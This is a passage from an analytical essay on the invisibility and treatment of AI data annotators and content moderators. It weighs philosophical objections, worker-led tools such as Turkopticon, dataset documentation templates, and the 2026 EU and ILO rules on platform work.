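It is less certain that invisibility caused the gaps in the law. AI Now Institute's *Why AI Needs Ethics from Below* reports that platforms class Venezuelan annotators as freelancers. Many food couriers have the same status, even though their customers see them every day. The argument is stronger for ethics codes, although Posada's observation concerns the late 2010s. Google has since adopted guidelines on paying data workers, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index has included questions to developers about wages. So far, data workers have been easier to include in ethics documents than to protect by law.

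### Colonial patterns

Pidoux and colleagues mapped 17 major firms whose data work spans 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients. They argue that outsourcing firms often choose locations for low labour costs and historical ties, and that these ties frequently reflect colonial relationships, such as the one between France and Madagascar.

The researchers borrow the term "digital apartheid" from the AI security researcher El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi. African moderators remove harmful posts for users elsewhere, while platforms spend little or nothing on moderating content in many African languages. Colonial powers took labour and resources from people they treated as inferior and kept the gains. The argument is that data work continues this injustice, and is more than a series of separate agreements, because it moves labour and profit along some of the same routes.

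A sceptic can explain much of where data work is done without colonial history, because firms look for low wages and a language they can use. In her debate with Honneth, Fraser traced most global injustice to systemic features of capitalism, such as companies moving production to increase profits. The United States never ruled Kenya or Venezuela, and American annotators have many of the same complaints as annotators there. Colonial rule also relied on force and denied people political rights, whereas African moderators have formed a union and taken legal action against Meta.

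Defenders of the colonial comparison can reply that colonial history helps to explain why wages are low in Madagascar and why people there speak French. This makes the argument difficult to test, because a study of whether French firms favour former colonies would remove part of the colonial effect if it controlled for wages and language. The comparison is persuasive for France and Madagascar but much weaker as an account of the whole industry.

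Combining it with Honneth's theory also causes a problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some recognition theorists believe that modern societies are the result of moral progress, and critics such as the philosopher Amy Allen see an affinity between this belief and colonial thinking. Pidoux and colleagues can use Honneth's idea of a struggle for recognition without accepting that belief.

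### People choose this work

Nobody forces most annotators to take the job, and many have good reasons to want it. Juan, a Venezuelan whom Miceli, Posada and Yang interviewed, could have earned a similar amount harvesting crops in Colombia, but annotation let him stay with his family. For many of the Argentine annotators, it meant a desk job after their families had done unlicensed cleaning or construction work for generations. It seems condescending for a well-paid academic to tell them that their best option is an injustice, and a campaign that drove clients away would leave them worse off.

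The usual reply is that a deal can benefit both sides and still be unfair. If a ship's captain demands a drowning man's life savings for a rescue, the man is right to accept, but the captain still exploits him. Some workers also have less choice than others. Miceli and Dinika report that firms have recruited refugees and people living in Kenyan slums, and that some migrants in Germany need the job to keep their residence permits.

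A worker can choose annotation without wanting the secrecy that comes with it. Juan preferred annotation to harvesting, but nobody offered him the same work with a named client and a right of appeal. If an employer could add these at little cost, Juan's decision to take the job does not justify leaving them out.

The remaining disagreement is about why hiring someone creates duties that ignoring them does not. A company that gives Juan a poor job does more for him than one that never hires in Venezuela, yet critics blame only the first. Critics can answer that the first company profits from his weak position, but its defenders will still find it odd to condemn the company that helped him.

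### Every supply chain hides workers

One view is that annotators are anonymous in the same way as most people who make things for sale, and that critics of AI are holding one industry to a special standard. Few people know who sewed their shirt or assembled their phone, and few would expect a shirt to come with a list of names. Trade among strangers would be impossible if every buyer had to know every worker.

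A custom can be wrong even if everybody follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an imaginary 18th-century lord who treats his maid as if she were invisible. His contemporaries might have thought him decent, but people today can still say that he failed to respect her. However, this example doesn't show that anonymity in trade is wrong.

The better reply is that AI differs from clothing in relevant ways. Some companies have sold people's judgement as the work of a machine, while clothing shops don't claim that their clothes were made without workers. Clothes sold in the United States must state their country of origin, but few AI developers say where their annotators live. AI researchers, unlike factories, also customarily credit contributors, so leaving annotators out of a paper departs from the field's own standards.

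These differences do not apply to every case. A company that openly buys labels for its own warehouse robots makes no false claim and publishes no paper. Someone who still thinks it wrongs its annotators will probably have to say the same about garment makers and their workers. Some critics would happily accept that, but their complaint would then be about markets in general, not AI in particular.

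### Credit goes to scarce skills

Water is more necessary than diamonds but costs far less, because buyers pay more for what is hard to replace. Similarly, model builders may get more pay and fame than labellers because they are harder to replace, rather than because anyone holds labellers in contempt.

Even Shapley's rule supports this objection. Suppose that any one of nine separate workforces could label the data for the $100 model. The developer now adds the full $100 unless it joins before all nine, which happens in one order out of ten. The developer gets

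$100 × 9/10 = $90,

and each workforce gets about $1.11. A rule meant to divide money fairly thus gives very little to people who are easy to replace.

But these shares depend on the nine workforces bargaining separately. If they formed a single union that the developer could not avoid, they would get $50 between them instead of $10, although their skills and the labels would be the same. How replaceable workers are therefore depends partly on whether they can organise. Scarcity also explains prices much better than it explains why workers are left out of the record. A developer can report that 5,000 people in Kenya ranked a chatbot's answers whether or not another 5,000 could have done it.

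Prestige does not follow scarcity or usefulness reliably either. Honneth points to jobs that lose status simply because more women do them. Whether any better standard exists remains in dispute. Markets reward output that others want, regardless of the skill it took, so they are a poor measure of achievement. But the political theorist Iris Marion Young doubted that anyone can find culturally neutral criteria of merit. If Young is right, no one can prove that annotators deserve more esteem or that engineers deserve the esteem they have.

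### Is erasure only a symptom?

Someone may argue that the injustice data workers suffer lies in their pay and lack of power rather than in their erasure. A company could thank its annotators by name and still cut their rates. If they had good wages, secure contracts and a union, few annotators would mind being left out of a technical report, just as many ghostwriters don't mind being left off a book's cover.

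Fraser gives this objection philosophical support, although she defends recognition. She warns that demands for recognition can displace demands for redistribution, and calls it "deeply deluded" to think that recognition alone could cure economic injustice, because markets partly follow their own logic. The case of the Venezuelan family who labelled street scenes fits her view, since nothing suggests they lost their income because anyone began to think less of their work.

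Higher pay alone would not end the erasure of data workers. If a platform doubled its pay and changed nothing else, a suspended worker still would not learn why. The woman who could not describe her job to her therapist still could not, and contractors would still have gaps in their CVs. Fraser makes a similar point with the example of a Black Wall Street banker who cannot get a taxi to stop. *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Tech* (2022) argues more generally that epistemic harms matter morally even when people suffer no other harm.

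Fraser also thinks that low status and low income can reinforce each other. If managers regard annotation as unskilled, they may pay little for it, and workers who need every hour's pay have less time to organise or complain. Erasure could then be partly a cause and partly a result of weak bargaining power.

Honneth treats pay as a form of recognition, so low wages reflect a low opinion of the work. Fraser replies that a company may lay off workers to raise profits even if it regards them highly. The evidence from data work favours Fraser here, since platforms have cut rates when competition allowed it.

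The theories differ most on well-paid workers. A lawyer who earns $400 an hour and agrees to stay anonymous has arguably been well paid for giving up credit, and on Fraser's account suffers no injustice. A follower of Honneth might still object that the public cannot value work it does not know about. The theories agree that something is wrong in the case of poorly paid annotators, but they lead to different priorities. If a union could win only one concession from a platform, an advocate of fair shares would ask for higher rates, a follower of Fricker might prefer a safe way to challenge the instructions, and Fraser would first ask what most prevents these particular workers from dealing with the platform as equals.

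## Does making data workers visible help them?

Visibility may not get data workers better treatment, although campaigns for them often ask for it in the belief that it will. Food couriers in Paris, for example, work in public view, and their bags usually carry the company's name. Yet *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that, in a survey of about 1,000 couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, respondents kept under €4 an hour after costs, roughly a third of the French minimum wage.

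Whether visibility helps data workers depends largely on who sees them. News stories make annotators visible to the public, dataset documentation to other researchers, tax declarations to the state, and forums to each other. Employers may already know how many seconds a worker spent on each task, but knowing this gives them no reason to pay more.

### Rating the requesters

In 2008 Lilly Irani and Six Silberman posted a task on Mechanical Turk that asked workers to imagine a bill of rights. The answers sometimes conflicted, but *Stories We Tell About Labor* (Irani and Silberman, 2016) lists eight recurring complaints, including low pay, late pay, fraudulent tasks, and requesters who refused payment without a clear reason or ignored messages.

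The two researchers responded by building Turkopticon, a website and browser add-on they launched in 2009. Workers used it to review requesters and rate them on pay, promptness, fairness and communication. The add-on displayed these ratings in Mechanical Turk's list of tasks, so other workers could see them before accepting a job. By 2016, Turkopticon had over 55,000 registered users and 287,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters, or about seven reviews per requester.

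Turkopticon showed workers which requesters to avoid, and workers could use it without revealing who they were to requesters or the public. *Interrupting invisibilities, bridging worlds*, an essay signed jointly as Irani-Silberman, reports that bad reviews led "more than a few" requesters to wonder why nobody was completing their tasks, and eventually to talk to workers.

The best evidence of what the ratings were worth comes from *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov. In field experiments, they found that working for requesters with good ratings paid about 40% more per hour, because the tasks took less time and the requesters rejected less work. Requesters with good ratings also got their tasks done faster, without any loss of quality.

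The 40% is the gain to a worker who picks good requesters, not a rise in everybody's pay. If good requesters post a limited number of tasks, the workers who get to those tasks first leave the bad requesters' tasks to others. Turkopticon could raise average pay only if requesters changed their behaviour to attract workers. The faster completion times gave them a reason to change, but a requester in no hurry could ignore a bad rating.

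Amazon could have solved part of the problem by requiring requesters to give a reason whenever they refused to pay. According to Irani and Silberman, when people asked executives why they did not fix the system, they replied that "the community" dealt with the problems, citing Turkopticon as one example. The tool helped workers avoid bad requesters, but it also gave Amazon an excuse not to change the rules.

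### How the press told the story

Turkopticon attracted 15 news articles between 2009 and 2015. Workers on Mechanical Turk followed the coverage closely in their forums, and some disliked it. Journalists usually told a story in which some technologists had built a "digital sweatshop", others had come to fix it, and the workers did nothing. Irani and Silberman call this the "design savior complex".

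The articles left out much of the workers' technical work. One worker, known as Miku, had kept a copy of Turkopticon running for times when the main site was slow, and its founders learned of this only in 2013. Another wrote a program that displayed Turkopticon's reviews in workers' forums. Tens of thousands of people used those forums, which workers ran and paid for, but one headline presented Turkopticon as "Union 2.0". A startup offered to buy Turkopticon from Irani and Silberman, who refused because it would have been worthless without the workers' reviews.

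Kristy Milland, who ran the forum TurkerNation, noticed that press coverage also brought new requesters to the site who expected to pay very little. Reporters described pay of $1 to $2 an hour to shock their readers, but some readers learned from the articles where to buy cheap labour. Milland gives no figures, so it is impossible to say how many came this way. Her account is plausible, though, because the articles exposed the low pay without challenging the idea that the work needed no skill.

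Irani and Silberman changed their approach. They refused to help journalists who would not speak to workers, and when a university course asked them for an expert on Mechanical Turk, they recommended a worker. They also helped build Dynamo, a site where workers could plan campaigns. In one of the first campaigns, Milland organised letters to Jeff Bezos in which workers described their lives. Major newspapers covered the campaign and presented the workers as its organisers.

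They still doubt that better stories about data workers are enough to help them. They argue that showing workers' inventiveness reveals where some of the value comes from, but does not explain why workers receive so little of it. A startup can pay by the phrase, get good translations because a worker loves Italian poetry, and present itself to investors as a software company. Investors could know all about that worker and still value the startup the same way.

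### Forms for describing a dataset

Documentation templates aim at a smaller audience, the researchers who use a dataset. Three of them ask about the people who made it:

- *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, asks who collected the data, such as students or crowdworkers, and how much they earned.
- Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for language data, ask how many annotators there were, what training they had, and about their age, gender, ethnicity, first language and social background.
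- CrowdWorkSheets, by Mark Díaz and colleagues (2022), asks why the team chose these annotators and this platform, how it set their pay, how annotators could contact it, and how it handled disagreement.

A data statement helps readers judge whose view of language a dataset reflects, so it can be complete without mentioning wages. CrowdWorkSheets is the most useful of the three templates for workers, because a team has to answer its questions about pay and contact while still designing the task. A datasheet filled in after the work is over can only record what happened.

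Use of documentation templates is voluntary and uneven. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Every section the site suggests was filled in for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. A completed section may still contain very little about annotators. In language research, where these templates are best known, Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers described annotator training for fewer than a fifth of annotation tasks.

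Documentation could raise pay if researchers were embarrassed to publish a low wage, or if reviewers rejected papers that reported one, but there is no good evidence that either happens often. Without that pressure, a datasheet can truthfully state that annotators earned $2 an hour, and other teams can still use the data. Datasheets also do little for annotators whose work never leaves a company, including most of those who rate chatbots' answers.

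### Giving annotators a say in the categories

Gao and colleagues' workshops on news about gender-related violence went further, because participants could change the categories. Seventy-nine people from 35 countries took part between December 2024 and October 2025. The first workshop was held online in three languages for 50 people. Small groups labelled news articles using a draft list of good and bad reporting practices, then discussed the results.

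Participants soon found problems the researchers had missed. The draft's example of sensational language was "passionate outburst", which became "crimen pasional" in the Spanish version, a phrase people have long used to excuse men who kill women. Participants also proposed a category for passive sentences that hide the perpetrator. The researchers added it and then held separate workshops in Spanish and English so groups could discuss usage in their own region.

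The first workshop was unpaid. For the later ones, participants received $60, or $100 if they led a discussion. Twenty-eight people went on to annotate articles alone, an average of 15.5 each, with a group chat and a weekly video call for support. They earned a flat $40, plus $50 to $150 if they did at least five articles. Someone who annotated one article therefore earned $40 for it, while someone who did 60 earned at most

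($40 + $150) ÷ 60 ≈ $3.17

per article. The researchers chose a flat payment because they did not want to reward only volume, but it meant that the most productive annotators earned the least for each article. The team also set the rates without consulting participants, and slow university payment systems delayed some of the money. The paper's acknowledgements include all the participants.

The workshops are good evidence that annotators can improve categories when asked, but weak evidence about data work as a job. The participants were activists, journalists and researchers who already cared about the subject, and many came from the organisers' own network. None relied on the project for their living. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that shared feminist commitments made agreement easier. A company with a deadline and thousands of annotators could more easily copy parts of the method,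 such as a paid hour to discuss draft instructions, than all of it.

### Workers who investigate and organise

In the Data Workers' Inquiry, data workers both choose the questions and answer them. The method adapts a questionnaire that Karl Marx published in 1880, asking French workers to describe their own conditions. Nineteen workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany did research among their colleagues, then published it in whatever form they liked, including comics, films and reports.

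This produces information that an outside researcher might not think to look for. Alexis Chávez investigated Mechanical Turk's practice of paying some workers in Amazon gift cards, which makes them more dependent on the company, especially in countries with unstable economies. Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, a clinical psychologist and former content moderator, designed a mental health programme for data workers. But most of the inquiries are testimony. The project aims at "tangible change", but a film about bad conditions can lead to change only if someone with power over those conditions responds.

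The inquiry also works with the Data Labelers Association, which began in Kenya and accepts workers from any country. The association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography and then work a second job, posing as a chatbot in sexual conversations with strangers. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Asia and other labellers developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress. The association wants better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events, in a Nairobi park, to recruit members.

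A sympathetic article in the online magazine Bot Populi says the association's goal is "not just recognition, but influence". It describes growing support in several African countries and alliances with ride-hailing drivers, but no agreement with an employer. One obstacle is that some contracts discourage or forbid dealing with labour organisations. Members also disagree about what legal status to demand. Drivers may like being independent contractors, whereas a labeller who works in an office every day with fixed hours and targets looks much more like an employee.

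### What the new laws require

The European Union's Platform Work Directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Simet and Bacciarelli had named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with them in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Germany and seven other countries had not published a draft. Until a country passes its law, workers there generally cannot use the directive against a private company in court.

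Under the directive, a platform that controls people's work counts as their employer unless it proves otherwise. This helps annotators because the burden of proof falls on the platform, which has the records. Platforms must also explain how their software judges workers, leave decisions to suspend or dismiss to a human, and provide a private channel where workers can talk and organise. They have to declare work in the country where it takes place, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). That would help labour inspectors find annotators who work from home.

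The directive covers platform work done inside the EU, wherever the platform is based. It therefore protects someone in Madrid who labels images for an American platform, but not someone in Nairobi who labels them for a company in Berlin.

A new treaty from the International Labour Organization (ILO) could reach further. The ILO's annual conference adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that the United States voted against the treaty, that the United Kingdom abstained, and that the treaty covers online data labelling and content moderation. The conference ran out of time to finish a companion document with detailed guidance.

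The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) gives workers a right to a written explanation when software makes a significant decision against them, and to a review if they lose pay or their account. Humans must be appropriately involved in this process. This would have helped the suspended Outlier worker who could reach only an automated support desk. States must also divide responsibility between platforms and the intermediaries that supply their workers, so Microsoft's platform UHRS and a vendor such as Clickworker could not just refer a complaint to each other.

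The convention is weakest on pay. It gives only employees a right to the minimum wage, and states need only "give consideration" to extending that right to contractors. No article makes clients responsible for pay or requires platforms to tell workers who the client is. One article requires states to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and platforms may cite that article when they refuse to name clients.

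It is also unclear how far the convention protects people from disturbing material. It lets workers leave a situation they reasonably believe poses an "imminent and serious danger" to life or health. De Stefano (2026), who advised the workers' side during the negotiations, argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that online workers should be able to use this right to stop viewing harmful content. But a platform could reply that harm from such images builds up slowly and is not imminent.

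| Worker | Does the EU directive apply? | Does the ILO convention apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor in Spain on an American microwork platform | Yes, once Spain has a national law | If Spain ratifies it |
| Contractor in Kenya on the same platform | No | If Kenya ratifies it |
| Office employee of a Kenyan outsourcing firm | No | Doubtful, unless the firm supplies workers to a platform |
| Contractor in the United States | No | Only if the US ratifies a treaty it voted against |

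The convention may not cover employees of outsourcing companies, because it defines a platform as a business that organises work with automated decision-making systems. An office where team leaders hand out the tasks might not qualify. Ordinary labour law already protects these employees, if their government enforces it.

Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) points out that the convention binds only countries that ratify it. The convention takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it cannot come into force before June 2027, and no data worker could rely on it in 2026.

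### A pay rise and a lost contract

Facebook moderators in Kenya have experienced both the benefits and the dangers of publicity. In February 2022 TIME magazine reported that some who worked for the outsourcing firm Sama took home as little as $1.50 an hour. Within weeks Sama raised their pay. In May, Daniel Motaung, who had lost his job at Sama after trying to organise colleagues, sued the firm and Facebook's owner, Meta.

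In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop doing content moderation, which put about 200 jobs at risk. Meta moved the work to another firm, Majorel. More than 180 moderators sued, alleging that Sama had dismissed them unlawfully and that Majorel would not hire former Sama workers. That May, moderators from several companies voted to form the African Content Moderators Union.

Sama said it wanted to concentrate on annotating data, so the timing does not prove that publicity ended the contract. But the moderators received the higher wage for less than a year, and the pay rise did not oblige Meta to keep buying from Sama. In April 2025 the Guardian reported that moderators for Majorel in Ghana were preparing legal action against Meta's contractor over similar harm.

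The lawsuits, unlike the news stories, led to a ruling that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenyan courts. Kenya's Court of Appeal issued it in September 2024, despite Meta's argument that the company was foreign and had not employed them. The ruling covered only jurisdiction, not whether Meta owed them anything. Still, moving a contract does not end a claim for harm that workers have already suffered.

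A platform that closes workers' accounts is not always retaliating against them. Mophat Okinyi's study for the Data Workers' Inquiry is about Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI that shut thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024. The timing alone cannot show whether Scale AI was responding to criticism, fraud or lower demand.

### Who is watching?

In *Interrupting Invisibility in a Global World* (2021), Noopur Raval asks for whom this kind of work is invisible. In Nairobi, the work is clearly visible to the neighbours. A giant sign outside Sama's office read "THE SOUL OF AI" for years. Koebler found that nearly everyone there had labelled data or moderated content, or knew someone who had, and learned on the way to interview a labeller that the Uber driver was one too.

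When campaigners call data workers invisible, they usually mean that customers and journalists in richer countries do not know about them. Customers and journalists can embarrass a famous company, but they cannot inspect an office in Nairobi, and they may lose interest after a week. Raval's question is a good test for any proposal because, to answer it, campaigners must say who will see the workers and what that person could do for them.

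Star and Strauss warned that making work visible can bring recognition but also closer surveillance. They discuss nurses who classified their tasks in detail so that hospitals would recognise work that usually went unrecorded. A hospital that can count these tasks can credit nurses for them, but it can also time the tasks and ask why one nurse takes longer than another.

Annotators face the same problem with unpaid waiting. To pay for it, a platform needs to know that a worker was looking for tasks, and the easiest way to check is to monitor their screen. Bot Populi reports that data workers often already have to install tracking software, which may collect personal data without their full consent. Workers could instead record this time themselves, as they did with the browser plug-in that measured unseen work on Mechanical Turk. Alternatively, a platform could pay a fixed amount for each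 hour a worker agrees to be available.

Being visible to colleagues also has risks. Some workers on Mechanical Turk told Irani and Silberman that they feared losing their accounts if they spoke out. An open forum lets workers compare requesters, but a manager can read it too. The EU directive's private channel is a sensible answer because it lets workers find each other without exposing what they say.

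### Bargaining, pay floors and liability

Publicity works by persuading a company to behave better. Other measures give workers or courts a way to make it do so.

Collective bargaining lets workers choose what to ask for, such as higher rates, a way to appeal bans or a client's name for their CVs. But it is difficult when thousands of others can do the same task and when contracts discourage contact with unions. The raters who worked on Google's search engine and won a raise had a union's support as well as a famous client, and this combination seems more promising than publicity alone.

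A minimum pay rate protects people who cannot bargain. Prolific, a British platform that recruits people for research and AI tasks, requires requesters to pay at least $8 an hour. The rule applies whether or not requesters sympathise with workers, and it covers new requesters attracted by stories of cheap labour. But a minimum for time spent on tasks does not cover time spent looking for them, and buyers who want to pay less can go to another platform. They can also avoid one country's legal minimum if they can move the work to another country.

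Making buyers liable extends responsibility for workers from the contractors that employ them to the companies that buy their work. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by American moderators who were employed by its contractors, not directly by Facebook, and who said the content had harmed their mental health. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing. About 11,250 people were eligible, so the settlement averaged roughly $4,600 each before legal fees.

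Liability can also prevent harm, because it changes what a buyer saves by ignoring the workers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a worker will win $20,000 for psychological injury. The expected cost is

0.01 × $20,000 = $200

per worker, so a buyer would save money by spending $150 on counselling and shorter shifts if that prevented the injury. If only a vendor with no assets is liable, the buyer's expected cost is close to zero and the $150 looks like a waste. These figures are invented, and a real buyer might react by avoiding countries where workers can sue.

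All three measures still need some kind of visibility. A union has to find its members, an inspector needs wage records, and a worker who wants to sue a buyer has to know who the buyer is. None of this requires the public to know workers' names. A platform could tell each annotator who the client is, give pay records to the labour inspectorate and let workers contact each other privately.
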